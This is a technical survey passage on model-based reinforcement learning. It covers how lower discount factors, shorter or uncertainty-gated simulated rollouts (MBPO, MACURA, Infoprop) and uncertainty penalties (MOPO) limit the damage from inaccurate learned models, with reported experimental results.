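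In practice a designer can't calculate the planning loss, because the true problem is unknown. Jiang and colleagues tried choosing γ by *cross-validation*. They divided the recorded transitions into three parts, built a model from two of them, and found a policy for each candidate γ. They then scored each policy, using the evaluation discount factor, in a model built from the remaining part. After using each part once as the test set, they chose the γ with the best average score. At every dataset size, the resulting loss was close to that of the best fixed γ for that size, whereas no single fixed γ did well at all sizes.

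Choosing γ by scoring policies in a model estimated from a test set is biased. A small test set gives a model that is less random than the world, because it leaves out outcomes that did not occur in the sample. A policy's long-run value is a nonlinear function of the transition probabilities, so errors in them do not average out even if each estimate is right on average. A short-sighted policy may therefore score well in the test model and do badly in the world. The bias shrinks quickly with more data, but designers most need help choosing γ when data are scarce.

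Jiang and colleagues found a similar pattern when the model was accurate but the search was not. They used RockSample, a benchmark in which a rover must work out which rocks are worth collecting. Before each move, a tree-search program simulated 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 possible futures. The best search depth was always somewhere in the middle of the range they tried, which went up to about 20 steps. It increased with the number of simulations, as it had with the amount of data in the other experiments. A deeper search spreads the same number of simulations over more possible futures, so its estimates are less reliable.

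### Errors in the value function

An earlier paper, *Biasing Approximate Dynamic Programming with a Lower Discount Factor* (Petrik and Scherrer, 2008), concerns agents that know the rules of their world but can't represent the value of every state. Petrik and Scherrer trained a program to play Tetris using a value function built from a few features of the board. A line is worth the same whenever the player removes it, so the natural discount factor, γ, is 1. The program removed about 4,000 lines per game with γ at 1, and just over 20,000 with γ between 0.84 and 0.88, an effective horizon of six to eight pieces.

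One explanation comes from the standard bound, in which the effect of an error in the value function grows with the cube of the effective horizon. Shortening the horizon therefore reduces this effect faster than it increases the loss from ignoring later rewards. Petrik and Scherrer doubt that this fully explains the benefit of a lower discount factor. The true loss grows at most in proportion to the horizon, so at a discount factor of 0.999 even a bound that grows with the square of the horizon can overstate the loss a thousandfold. A smaller bound at a lower discount factor is therefore weak evidence of a smaller loss.

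Petrik and Scherrer suggest that the timing of rewards also matters. A Tetris board is ten squares wide and each piece has four, so a player removes a line every 2.5 pieces on average. The value function can be wrong at every step, so a lower γ removes more error than reward. Their formula for this effect still predicts an improvement only when the value function is very poor. If the true effective discount factor in Tetris is 0.99, the error must be at least 0.4 on a scale where guessing the same value for every board scores 0.5. The fivefold gain is a strong experimental result, but neither bound fully explains it.

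### Discounting as regularisation

In statistics, *regularisation* means restraining a model so that it does not fit noise, often by penalising large values. Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, show that a lower discount factor does exactly this to an agent that learns its values by bootstrapping. Such an agent changes its estimate V(s) in proportion to

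r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where r is the reward and s′ is the next state. Multiplying by γ_eval/γ and rearranging gives

(γ_eval/γ)r + γ_eval V(s′) − V(s) − ((γ_eval − γ)/γ)V(s)

Learning with a lower discount factor γ gives the same result as learning with the full discount factor γ_eval, scaled-up rewards, a smaller learning rate and a penalty on the square of each value estimate. The penalty pulls each estimate V(s) towards zero. If γ_eval is 0.99, the penalty's weight is 0.05 at γ = 0.9 and 0.49 at γ = 0.5.

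The penalty applies each time a state appears in the data, so it restrains the estimates for common states most and doesn't affect unvisited states. Amit and colleagues therefore expected lowering γ to help less when the data covered states unevenly, and tests on 1,000 small grid worlds confirmed this. A lower γ also helped less when the agent's random movements quickly took it all over the grid, because even a short dataset then represented the whole problem well.

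They also trained simulated robots for at most 200,000 steps and judged them on their undiscounted reward. The best discount factors were around 0.99 with 200,000 steps and generally lower with fewer. A standard penalty on the weights of the value network sometimes worked better than lowering the discount factor and sometimes worse. On the grid worlds, the two methods were about equally good. So an agent can get at least part of the benefit of a short horizon while keeping a long one, if it regularises its value estimates in another way.

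A similar equivalence holds for agents that plan with a learned model. *Rethinking Discount Regularization* (Rathnam, Parbhoo and colleagues, 2024) proves that planning with a lower discount factor γ gives the same policy as planning with the full discount factor γ_eval in an altered model. At each step of the altered model, with probability ε = (γ_eval − γ)/γ_eval, the next state is drawn from a fixed distribution, regardless of the current state and action. Any distribution gives the same policy, because the draw doesn't depend on what the agent does and so adds the same constant to the value of every action. If γ_eval is 0.99, planning at γ = 0.9 is like expecting a random relocation at one step in eleven, and planning at γ = 0.5 is like expecting one at nearly half of all steps.

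Using a single discount factor for the whole problem makes the prior strongest where the agent has enough data to do without it. In Bayesian statistics, one can express a prior belief as a number of imaginary observations added to the real ones. To keep ε at one in eleven everywhere, the designer must add one imaginary observation for every ten real ones. For the delivery robot, that means adding 100 imaginary trips on a street it has driven 1,000 times, but only one on a street it has driven ten times.

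Rathnam and colleagues instead add the same number of imaginary observations to every state-action pair, so that their influence shrinks as real data arrive. This did better than a lower discount factor across the environments they tested. They also derive a formula that sets the amount of regularisation separately for each pair. Jiang and colleagues collected their data by starting in random states and taking random actions, which spread the data fairly evenly and so favoured a single discount factor. Agents usually collect data while pursuing a goal, which produces many observations of a few states and hardly any of the rest.

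*Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* tests two ways of limiting the planner without changing its discount factor. In one, the planner looks for the best policy assuming that the agent will act at random a certain share of the time, which makes it harder to tailor a plan to quirks of the model. On Jiang and colleagues' random problems, a moderate amount of randomness worked best, and the best amount fell as data accumulated, much as the best γ rose. The similarity may be partly because random actions make the distant future matter less, so this method also shortens the effective horizon.

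The other method limits the complexity of the policy. The task was Lunar Lander, in which an agent lands a small spacecraft by firing its thrusters. The model was learned from 40,000 recorded episodes, and the policy was a neural network with between 1 and 2,000 units in its hidden layer. Performance in the learned model kept improving as the network grew, but performance in the real task began to fall after about 250 units. The experiment varied the size of the network rather than the discount factor, so a planner can overfit its model for reasons other than a long horizon, and a designer can reduce overfitting without shortening the horizon.

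### Learning from a fixed dataset

An agent that learns *offline*, such as a hospital system that learns from past treatments, has only a fixed set of records and cannot try anything out. *On the Role of Discount Factor in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) derives a bound for this setting with the same trade-off as Jiang and colleagues' Theorem 2. The bound also includes a term for how well the data cover the situations that the best policy would encounter. Worse coverage, like having less data, calls for a lower γ.

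They tested this on simulated walking robots. Each dataset contained 50 trajectories from a moderately skilled policy and up to 100 fragments of random behaviour. The next table shows results for two learning methods. TD3+BC learns without a model and keeps its policy close to the recorded behaviour, while COMBO also trains on rollouts from a learned model. The lower γ was 0.9 for COMBO on the hopper and 0.95 otherwise. Scores run roughly from 0 to 100.

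| Robot and random fragments | TD3+BC, γ = 0.99 | TD3+BC, lower γ | COMBO, γ = 0.99 | COMBO, lower γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, none | 62.0 | 52.2 | 26.1 | 65.5 |
| Walker, 100 | 2.1 | 46.6 | 13.3 | 70.7 |
| Hopper, none | 52.5 | 51.0 | 1.5 | 53.5 |
| Hopper, 100 | 1.5 | 46.3 | 1.3 | 52.3 |
| Half-cheetah, none | 45.3 | 46.9 | 32.6 | 27.6 |
| Half-cheetah, 100 | 47.3 | 46.1 | 30.0 | 29.3 |

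On the walker and the hopper, a lower γ prevented TD3+BC from collapsing when the data included random behaviour. With clean data, it lowered the walker's score by about ten points. COMBO, the model-based method, needed the lower γ on both robots even with clean data. On the half-cheetah, lowering γ made little difference to TD3+BC and made COMBO slightly worse. Each figure is an average of only three runs, but most of the gaps are far larger than the variation between runs.

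Hu and colleagues also varied the number of skilled trajectories from 0 to 1,000 and found that the best γ rose as the number increased. They recommend higher discount factors for the standard datasets, which are much larger. The best γ also rose when TD3+BC held its policy more strongly to the recorded behaviour, so a designer who adds another form of regularisation should expect to lengthen the horizon again.

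A low discount factor can also act as pessimism. Hu and colleagues prove that it gives the policy an agent would choose if, with a small probability at each step, an adversary could send it to the worst possible state. In tests without the usual offline safeguards, lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.9 raised the score from 2.2 to 106.4 on a task in which a robot hand opens a door, but neither setting worked on a task in which the hand moves a ball. Overall, the approach did worse than the best offline methods. Hu and colleagues attribute this to its being "coarse", since it applies the same discount factor to every state and action.

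### Lengthening the horizon as the agent learns

If the best horizon depends on the model's accuracy, it should lengthen as the model improves. *POMRL* (Khetarpal, Vernade and colleagues, 2022) tested this with an agent that faces a series of related tasks. The delivery robot would be in this position if it moved to a new district each week. It would get only a few trips in each one, but traffic follows similar patterns everywhere, so it could start with the average pattern from the districts it already knows and adjust from there.

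In one experiment, an agent solved 15 tasks similar to Jiang and colleagues' random problems, with only five samples per state-action pair in each. For each new task, it combined a model estimated from those samples with the average of the models from earlier tasks. The best discount factor γ rose from below 0.5 to above 0.7 over the 15 tasks, and the planning loss fell. When the tasks had little in common, the average helped little and the best γ stayed around 0.5.

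In a simpler test, Khetarpal and colleagues kept the data fixed and mixed the true average model into the agent's estimate. The best γ rose as they mixed in more of the true model, which shows that accuracy matters even when the number of samples stays the same.

They also tried two schedules for raising γ from task to task. One is based on an estimate of how many useful samples the agent has gathered so far, including those from earlier tasks. The other follows the shape of their bound on the planning loss and adds an offset of 0.25 to 0.5, because early on the bound alone would lead to hardly any planning. Both did better than planning with the full discount factor throughout. The schedule based on the bound also beat the best fixed γ and did almost as well as choosing the best γ separately for each task. The designer still has to choose the offset, and the values that worked were found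 on the same random problems.

### When a short horizon costs little

How much an agent loses by planning less far ahead depends on the problem. *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning* (Jiang, Singh and Tewari) studies this loss for agents with an accurate model, and *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lefebvre and Durand, 2025) extends the analysis to learned models. The loss is small if the agent's actions have little influence on which state comes next, or if all states are about equally valuable. For example, if a shop's recommendation today has no effect on what its customers will want tomorrow, the shop can choose the best recommendation for today and ignore the future.

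Every problem with finitely many states and actions also has a *Blackwell discount factor*, above which the optimal policy no longer changes. An agent gains nothing by planning with a higher γ, even if its model is perfect, and with a learned model, the higher γ increases its error. If a task's Blackwell discount factor is 0.8, planning at 0.99 has no benefit, however the designer judges the result.

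Lefebvre and Durand argue that the Blackwell discount factor tends to be lower when the agent can't see the full state. They generated 10,000 random problems with 10 states each and merged the states into 8, 6, 4, 2 or 1 groups. The agent could not tell apart the states within a group. The Blackwell discount factor tended to fall as the number of groups decreased. With a single group, the agent had no information about its situation, so it had nothing to plan for and γ = 0 was sufficient.

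They also trained agents on cart-pole with different amounts of sensor noise and discount factors from 0 to 0.98. Without noise, agents with the highest discount factor got the most reward. With moderate noise, those with lower discount factors could do better. With heavy noise, no agent learned the task. These agents learned without a model, so the result is about discounting in general, not planning with an inaccurate model.

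In the random problems, the agent also had no memory of observations before its latest one. An agent with a memory can act now to learn something it can use later, as when a driver detours to a hilltop to see which roads are clear. The detour helps only after several steps, so an agent with a very short horizon would not take it. Partial observability may therefore require a longer horizon in some tasks, which these experiments do not test.

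### Rewards that arrive late

However good its model, an agent with a low discount factor will pass up many modest gains that are worth waiting for under the task's objective. Suppose it can take a reward of 1 now or wait 20 steps for a larger one. Waiting for a reward of 2 requires a γ above 0.966, or an effective horizon of at least 29 steps, while waiting for a reward of 100 requires a γ above only 0.794, or about 5 steps. An agent with a short effective horizon can therefore still pursue a distant reward if it is large enough. But at γ = 0.65, the highest average Jiang and colleagues found for the best discount factor, even the reward of 100 is worth only 0.02 now.

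If the only reward comes at the end, there may be nothing closer to divert the agent. With exact value estimates, it will then head for the goal at any γ above zero, because a tiny value is still better than none. In practice, though, the estimates have errors. At γ = 0.65, a reward of 1 that is 16 steps ahead adds about 0.001 to the value of the present state. If the value function is wrong by more than that, the agent can't tell whether it is moving towards the goal or away from it.

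This also limits what one can infer from Tetris. A Tetris player scores every few moves, so a horizon of six to eight pieces still includes several rewards. Hu and colleagues tested a task in which a simulated ant receives a reward only when it reaches the end of a maze. In the large maze, the success rate was 45.7 per cent with a discount factor of 0.98 and 37.8 per cent with 0.99. In the small maze, the rates were about equal. A small reduction therefore helped in the large maze even though the only reward came at the end, but a γ of 0.98 still gives an effective horizon of 50 steps.

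## Choosing how many steps to simulate during training

An agent can keep a high discount factor and still limit its reliance on the model by simulating only a few steps at a time. This is common among agents that use the model only to generate practice data for a policy, which are called *Dyna-style* agents after a system Richard Sutton described around 1990. Their designers have to decide how long each simulated run should be.

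### Branched rollouts

Until 2019, many agents that learned inside a model began every rollout at the start of the task. To practise the last part of a trip, the delivery robot would first have to simulate everything since the depot. A task of 1,000 steps needed rollouts of up to 1,000 steps, and the models were not accurate enough for that, so researchers often tested such agents on shortened tasks. Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, start each rollout from a state that the agent has really visited, which they call a *branched rollout*. Their method, model-based policy optimisation (MBPO), repeats four steps:

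1. The agent acts in the real world with its current policy and records each step: the state, the action, the reward and the next state.
2. It trains an ensemble of seven models on this record.
3. It picks recorded states at random and simulates k steps from each, choosing actions with its current policy. For each prediction it uses one of the seven models, picked at random.
4. It adds the simulated steps to a second record and trains its policy and value function on them.

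The robot might start from a moment last Tuesday when it drove straight on outside the market, and simulate the next three minutes as if it had turned left. This lets it practice a decision near the end of a trip without simulating the beginning. Short rollouts also take little compute, so the agent can run many of them. MBPO simulates 400 for every real step and then updates its policy 20 to 40 times, which is more than model-free methods can usually do without becoming unstable.

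The value function still covers the rest of the task when k is small, so a small k does not shorten the planning horizon. Each simulated step becomes a separate training example, so k changes which states the agent practises in. At k = 1, every example starts in a state the agent really visited, and only the action and its result are new. At k = 15, fourteen of every fifteen examples start in a simulated state. Some of these states are useful for practice because the current policy would reach them and earlier policies never did, but the model's errors can grow for up to fourteen steps before an example starts.

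### The MBPO bounds

Janner and colleagues tried to derive the best k from two quantities. The first, ε_π, is how far the current policy has moved from the one that collected the data. It is the share of probability that the two policies put on different actions, in the state where they differ most. The other, ε_m, is the average share of probability that the model puts on the wrong next states, in situations that the old policy encountered. If no reward is larger than r_max, the return in branched rollouts can overstate the policy's true return by at most

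2r_max [ γᵏ⁺¹ε_π/(1−γ)² + (γᵏ + 2)ε_π/(1−γ) + k(ε_m + 2ε_π)/(1−γ) ]

The terms with γᵏ come from the old policy, which chose the recorded states. They shrink as k grows, because more of the experience then comes from the current policy. The last term comes from errors in the model and grows with k. This looks like a trade-off, but adding one more step to the rollout changes the bracket by

(ε_m + 2ε_π − γᵏε_π) / (1−γ)

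Since γᵏ is never more than 1, this is always positive, so every simulated step makes the bound worse. Taken literally, the bound favors k = 0, which means not using the model at all.

The cause is the 2ε_π in the last term. It amounts to assuming that when the policy changes by some amount, the model's error may rise by twice that amount. Janner and colleagues checked how much it really rises. They trained a model on data from one policy, then kept improving the policy without retraining the model, and measured the model's error on the states that each new policy visited. The error did grow as the policy moved away from the original, but it grew more slowly when the model had more training data. They therefore replaced ε_m + 2ε_π with ε_m′, an estimate of the model's error under the current policy, which gives

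2r_max [ γᵏ⁺¹ε_π/(1−γ)² + γᵏε_π/(1−γ) + kε_m′/(1−γ) ]

Now one more step changes the bracket by (ε_m′ − γᵏε_π)/(1−γ). Another step helps as long as γᵏε_π is larger than ε_m′, so the best length is where the two are equal:

k = ln(ε_π/ε_m′) / ln(1/γ) ≈ ln(ε_π/ε_m′) / (1−γ)

The table gives the result for γ = 0.99 and a policy change of ε_π = 0.1.

| Model error ε_m′ | Best k | Bound at best k, in units of r_max |
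|---|---|---|
| 0.1 or more | 0 | 2,000 |
| 0.09 | 11 | 1,989 |
| 0.05 | 69 | 1,690 |
| 0.01 | 230 | 658 |

Simulated data are useful here because they correct for the recorded data having come from an older policy. The more the policy has changed since then, the worse the model can be and still be worth using. If the policy has hardly changed, even a good model may not be worth using. The best number of steps depends only on the ratio of the model's error to the error from using old data, so at γ = 0.99 each halving of the model's error adds about 69 steps.

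The bounds in the table are too loose for these numbers to serve as recommendations. At γ = 0.99, no policy can earn more than 100 r_max, and every bound is at least six times that. Minimising such a loose bound may not minimise the real loss. Janner and colleagues concluded only that short rollouts could be worth using if the model generalises well enough, and they chose k by experiment.

### Fixed and scheduled lengths

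The MBPO experiments used simulated robots on the standard 1,000-step tasks. On Hopper, a one-legged robot that has to hop forwards, the best results came from simulating k = 1 step for the first 20,000 real steps, then raising k gradually to 15 by step 100,000, as the model improved. For the other robots, k rose to 25 on the four-legged ant and the humanoid, and stayed at 1 on the half-cheetah and the two-legged walker.

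With these settings, MBPO learned much faster than model-free methods. On the ant, it did as well after 300,000 real steps as soft actor-critic (SAC), the model-free method it uses to train its policy, did after 3 million. To check that the speedup came from the model, Janner and colleagues also ran SAC on Hopper with a similarly large number of updates per real step but no simulated data. This sped up SAC's learning only marginally.

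Most of the benefit didn't depend on long rollouts. On Hopper, one-step rollouts (k = 1) retained much of the gain. At k = 200 the model was still fairly accurate, but the agent learned less well than with shorter rollouts, and at k = 500 the simulated data were too inaccurate for it to learn effectively. One-step rollouts were also hard to improve on when the agent used its simulations to refine its value estimates rather than to generate practice data.

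These results are from 2019, cover one type of model and a handful of tasks, and don't test the formula. The formula would give k = 15 if the model's error were 86 per cent of the policy change, and k = 200 if it were 13 per cent. Either is possible, since nobody compared the formula's k with the best k on any of these tasks.

The short rollouts seemed to prevent model exploitation. When Janner and colleagues ran a trained Hopper policy in both the model and the real task, the returns were highly correlated, and across the tasks the model tended to underestimate returns. But when they replayed one fixed list of 450 actions 1,000 times in the same model, the simulated runs diverged and the robots lost their hopping rhythm. As in the cart-pole experiments of Wissmann and colleagues, a model that predicts poorly under fixed actions can still be accurate for a policy that reacts to the simulated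 state.

A schedule has two drawbacks. The designer must guess how quickly the model will improve, and the agent uses the same k everywhere. The delivery robot's predictions may be accurate for ten minutes on the ring road, which it drives daily, but for only two in the old town. A k of five would leave half the reliable range unused on the ring road and produce three minutes of misleading practice in the old town.

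### Learning where the model goes wrong

Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, train the agent to predict how wrong its own model will be. The record shows what really happened after each step, so the agent can compare this with the model's prediction and calculate the distance W between them. It then treats W as if it were a reward and learns how much of it will accumulate over the next h steps:

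E(s, a, h) = W(s, a) + γE(s′, a′, h−1)

where s′ is the real next state, a′ is the next action, and E is zero when h is zero. This is the same bootstrapping that agents use to learn values, also known as *temporal-difference learning*. It lets the robot learn that its model is accurate on the present street but will fail at the junction three minutes ahead, without running a rollout to find out. It also needs no new data. Because the policy keeps changing, the designer must decide which action to use for a′. The most cautious option is the action with the largest predicted error.

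The agent uses E to decide how much to trust simulated value estimates. An h-step estimate adds up h simulated rewards and the value of the last simulated state. Xiao and colleagues prove that the model's contribution to the error of this estimate is at most a constant times the accumulated error. The constant depends on how sharply value changes between neighbouring states, which the agent doesn't know, so there is no obvious threshold at which to stop. The agent therefore averages the estimates for all lengths up to a maximum, weighting each in proportion to exp(−E/τ), where the designer sets τ.

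Suppose the robot's accumulated errors for 0, 1, 2 and 3 steps are 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 5. With τ = 1, the weights are 37, 33, 30 and 0.2 per cent. The robot uses the first two steps and almost entirely ignores the third.

One test used a maze with four rooms and a model that was perfect in three of them and completely wrong in the fourth. An agent with a fixed rollout length failed to learn because its value estimates diverged. The adaptive agent used long rollouts in the good rooms and short ones near the bad room, and did better than both the fixed-length agent and a model-free one. The maze favoured the adaptive agent because the model's errors were all in one place and easy to learn. Real models are often wrong in places the agent has rarely visited, where E also has little data to learn from.

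The averaging also has a drawback when the model is good. If the model is perfect, all lengths get equal weight, so the average length is only half the maximum.

### Stopping when the models disagree

Most later methods use ensemble disagreement as the signal, because the agent can calculate it even in states it has never visited. *Trust the Model When It Is Confident* (2020) introduced one of the first, M2AC. After each simulated step, M2AC ranks the rollouts by uncertainty, keeps a fixed share with the lowest uncertainty and ends the rest. It also subtracts a penalty from the reward where the models disagree.

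*Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (Frauenknecht, Eisele and colleagues, 2024) criticizes M2AC's ranking because it keeps a fixed share of the predictions. M2AC keeps the best predictions early in training, when all of them may be bad, and discards the same share later, when most are good. The mix of rollout lengths therefore never changes, however much the model improves.

They also criticized M2AC's measure of uncertainty, which compares one randomly chosen model's prediction with the combined prediction of the others. On a simulated pendulum whose true motion they could calculate, this measure was noisy and was low in some places where the predictions were badly wrong. In their tests on simulated robots, M2AC generally did worse than MBPO. However, the original M2AC may perform better, because they had to write their own version without public code and had trouble getting it to learn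 stably.

Their own method, MACURA, replaces the ranking with a threshold, κ. At each step, it averages the disagreement between every pair of models in the ensemble. If the average exceeds κ, MACURA discards that step and ends the rollout. Rollouts last at most ten steps.

MACURA sets the threshold κ from how much the models disagree on the first step of each rollout. These steps start from real states, so they show how much disagreement is normal in familiar situations. MACURA takes the 95th percentile of these values, averages it over all rounds of simulation so far, and multiplies the average by a factor ξ that the designer chooses. At ξ = 1, a rollout ends when the models disagree more than they do on about 95 per cent of first steps.

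MACURA's theoretical argument is a bound that depends on the model's largest error within the region where the agent allows rollouts. An agent can therefore limit the effect of model error by restricting where it simulates, and it doesn't have to keep every rollout to the same length. The bound uses the model's true error, which the agent can't measure, so MACURA relies on disagreement being high wherever the true error is high. On the pendulum, disagreement closely matched the true error.

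On the walker, MACURA's rollouts were short at first and lengthened as the model improved. Meanwhile κ, the tolerance that defines the reliable range, usually falls during training. Frauenknecht and colleagues explain that rough data are good enough for learning a first policy, but refining a good one takes more precise data. When they kept κ fixed on the humanoid task, learning became unstable.

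MACURA learned substantially faster than MBPO and M2AC on most tasks, with the largest gains on the humanoid and the ant. Some of this advantage came from how it explored. MACURA added *pink noise* to its actions, which is random variation that persists over several steps. The other two methods used no noise. MBPO could compete with MACURA on some tasks when it also used pink noise and a carefully tuned schedule. When no method used noise, MACURA still performed best on most tasks. The clearest evidence for the threshold itself comes from a test on the humanoid, where replacing it with M2AC's ranking reduced performance substantially.

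The method still needs tuning. Frauenknecht and colleagues used values of the threshold ξ from 0.3 on the walker to 30 on Hopper, although they report that a fairly broad range worked on the humanoid. The agent exploits errors in the model if ξ is too high, but they were surprised to find that learning also becomes unstable if it is too low. They suggest that a low threshold leaves only a narrow set of practice data, to which the value function overfits.

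### Separating model error from randomness in the world

MACURA checks each step separately, so a rollout can pass every check while many small errors add up. This is why it needs a limit of ten steps. *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2025), from the same group, proposes a method called Infoprop that keeps a running total of the error and changes how the agent simulates each step.

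MBPO and MACURA pick a random model from the ensemble for each prediction. Differences between the models then show up in the simulation as if they were randomness in the world. In a simple random-walk test, this made the simulated paths spread out much more than the real ones.

Suppose the robot's models predict, on average, that the next street will take 10 minutes. Each model gives a standard deviation of 1 minute for the randomness of traffic, and the models' averages have a standard deviation of half a minute. Picking a model at random and sampling from it gives a total variance of 1² + 0.5² = 1.25, although the real variance is 1.

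Infoprop treats each sample as a noisy reading of what would really happen and removes the noise with a Kalman update, the standard formula for combining noisy measurements. Here the update keeps 1/1.25, or 80 per cent, of the sample's distance from the average of 10 minutes, so a sample of 12 minutes becomes 11.6. Infoprop then adds fresh randomness with a variance of 0.2, which brings the total variance back to 1.

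The 0.2 also serves as a signal. It measures how unsure the agent is about which real outcome the sample corresponds to, and it would be zero if the models agreed exactly. Infoprop converts this uncertainty into bits of lost information and adds them up along the rollout. The rollout ends in either of two cases:

- A single step loses more information than 99 per cent of predictions on the recorded data do.
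- The total loss exceeds 100 times the loss of a very good prediction, one at the 1st percentile.

The agent applies both tests to each state variable separately, so one bad variable is enough to end the rollout.

These changes allowed much longer rollouts. On Hopper, after 120,000 real steps, Infoprop produced rollouts of up to 100 steps whose states still resembled the real data. MBPO's rollouts lasted only 11 steps, but their states were already widely scattered. When Frauenknecht and colleagues let all three methods run for up to 100 steps, MACURA's rollouts were fairly consistent at first but not over the full length.

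Longer rollouts did not reliably bring a matching gain in the agent's performance, even when the simulated data were good. Infoprop's average rollouts were longer than those of the other methods on every task in the main comparison except the ant, where they became shorter during training, perhaps because the model had overfitted to its earliest data. Infoprop clearly beat MBPO, but it did about as well as MACURA on some tasks and better on others.

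### When more accurate data make learning worse

On the humanoid, Infoprop became unstable towards the end of training. Frauenknecht and colleagues found that its simulated data still matched the real data then, so compounding error does not seem to have been the cause. The value function's training error rose sharply as performance fell. They think the value function had overfitted and lost some of its ability to learn from new data.

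One experiment on Hopper varied the strictness of the single-step test. With the limit at the 97th percentile, the simulated data were more accurate than at any other setting, but the agent's returns were unstable throughout training. With the limit at the 99.99th percentile, which let in much less certain predictions, learning was more stable than at the standard 99th percentile. With layer normalisation added to the policy and value networks, learning was stable even at the 97th percentile.

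Filtering simulated rollouts more strictly can make an agent worse even when it improves the data. The formula for the rollout length k from the MBPO bound leaves this out, because it includes only the model's error and the change in policy. The best amount of simulation also depends on how well the value function can be trained on the data. If short or heavily filtered rollouts give poor results, the remedy may be to regularise the value function rather than change the rollout length.

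Long training causes similar problems. When Frauenknecht, Eisele and colleagues extended training on the half-cheetah from 400,000 real steps to 1 million, both MBPO and MACURA became unstable. They blame repeated training on similar data, which can cause the model or the value function to overfit. A stopping rule that works for the usual length of a benchmark may not be enough for an agent that keeps learning indefinitely.

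### Infoprop on a real robot

In *Learning to Race in Minutes*, Subhasish, Hose and Trimpe (2026) used Infoprop to train a small physical unicycle robot, the Mini Wheelbot, to race around a track. Tiny differences in how the robot drives its motors quickly lead to different movements, which makes long predictions difficult. But it has to plan well ahead to take corners, because it can steer only indirectly.

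They began with one minute of data from driving the robot by joystick while an existing controller kept it upright. After that, the robot collected its own data, and a computer cluster trained the model and the policy. The robot completed its first lap after six minutes of real driving and reached its best performance after eleven. It averaged 0.5 metres per second, compared with 0.15 under the joystick controller, and had learned to take fast corners by slipping in a controlled way, which is hard to reproduce in a physics simulator.

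This was a single training run, and the joystick controller wasn't built for racing. Subhasish and colleagues didn't compare Infoprop with shorter rollouts or another stopping rule. The experiment shows that long rollouts in a learned model can be good enough to train a real robot, but a fixed k of 10 might have worked too.

Long rollouts have a clearer purpose when an agent has to avoid accidents. A delivery robot that enters a narrow alley may drive without trouble for several minutes before it finds that it can't turn round. *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that learns a safety filter from long Infoprop rollouts. When the policy proposes an action that would eventually lead to a failure, the filter substitutes the closest action that would not.

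The filter also counts it as a failure when the agent enters a region where the model is uncertain. This makes the agent very cautious at first, but the region it may enter grows as it gathers data. The reported number of failures is about a hundred times lower than with methods that limit only the expected number, though the filter can't guarantee safety.

### When disagreement misses the error

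M2AC, MACURA and Infoprop all rely on the models in an ensemble disagreeing when a rollout goes wrong, so they won't detect a mistake that every model makes. This assumption has held up fairly well in experiments so far, but in those the model received the robot's joint positions and speeds directly, whereas many agents have to work from camera images.

In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) tested the type of model that Dreamer agents use, which compresses images into an internal state and predicts how that state will change. They trained agents on four simulated robot tasks, five times each. They then ran 50-step rollouts, some from familiar states and some from states where the ensemble disagreed most. To measure the true error, they repeated the same actions in the physics simulator and compared the robot's body positions.

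The error grew along the rollouts from both familiar and unfamiliar starting states. Disagreement stayed low throughout the rollouts from familiar states. From unfamiliar states, it began high but quickly fell to the same low level, even though the predicted positions were still wrong.

Berger and colleagues think that these models pull a rollout back towards situations that were common in training. It is as if the delivery robot got lost in the old town and its models all predicted that it would soon be back on the ring road. Their predictions about the traffic there would match, even though the robot was somewhere else. The researchers' evidence is mainly plots of the models' internal states, and they call the explanation an observation that still needs formal analysis.

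The models also overestimated rewards. Rollouts drift toward familiar situations, which tend to have high rewards because a trained agent spends much of its time doing well. A policy that learns from such rollouts may become overconfident.

Berger and colleagues' results suggest that a stopping rule based on disagreement would often fail here, though they did not test one. A rule that checked each step separately would stop some rollouts at an unfamiliar starting state but let the others continue once disagreement had fallen. A running total of disagreement would grow only about as fast as it does in familiar states. Berger and colleagues doubt that better uncertainty estimates alone would solve the problem, because it seems to come from the way these models represent the world. A fixed limit, such as DreamerV3's 15 steps, can't adapt to the state, but it does end a rollout that has gone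 wrong without the models disagreeing.

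## Penalising predictions the model is unsure of

A designer can keep the full horizon and subtract a penalty λu from the predicted reward wherever the model's predictions are uncertain, instead of lowering the discount factor or shortening the rollouts. The delivery robot can then plan an hour ahead on the ring road, but it will take a route through lanes it has never driven only if that route's predicted reward is still higher than the alternatives' after the penalties are subtracted.

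Researchers developed such penalties mainly for offline learning. An agent that keeps acting in the world will find out that a lane is a dead end and correct its model, but an offline agent can't make that correction, so its planner may exploit the same mistake indefinitely.

### A lower bound on the true return

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, derive the penalty from a bound. Suppose a policy runs in the model for j steps and in the real world after that. Raising j by one replaces a real step with a simulated one, which changes the expected return by the model's error in predicting the value of the next state. The sum of these changes, from a run entirely in the real world to one entirely in the model, is the gap between predicted and true return. The gap therefore depends only on the one-step errors in the states the rollout visits.

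Let u be an estimate that is never smaller than the distance between the predicted and true distributions of the next state, and let c be the most that one unit of this distance can change the next state's value. Then

true return ≥ expected sum of γᵏ(rₖ − λuₖ) along the rollout, with λ = γc

The right-hand side is the policy's return in the model after the penalty. An agent that maximises it gets at least that much return in the real world. Yu and colleagues also prove that the agent's real return is at least that of any other policy minus 2λ times the discounted uncertainty that the other policy accumulates in the model. The policy that collected the data should accumulate little uncertainty, so the agent should roughly match that policy's return. The agent can also match a much better policy if that policy stays where the model is accurate.

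In practice, nobody has a u that is guaranteed to be large enough. Each of MOPO's models predicts a mean and a standard deviation for the next state, and MOPO uses the largest standard deviation in the ensemble as u. That standard deviation includes randomness in the world, so the robot would also be penalised for using a familiar street with erratic traffic. Otherwise MOPO mostly follows MBPO, usually with rollouts of one or five steps.

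Yu and colleagues compared this penalty with three alternatives. The table shows average returns.

| Task | No penalty | MOPO's penalty | Ensemble disagreement | True model error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, running | 6,409 | 6,406 | 6,449 | 6,984 |
| Walker, walking | 1,421 | 1,916 | 1,924 | – |
| Half-cheetah, jumping | −981 | 4,017 | 3,577 | 3,818 |
| Ant, running at an angle | 19 | 2,531 | 2,256 | – |

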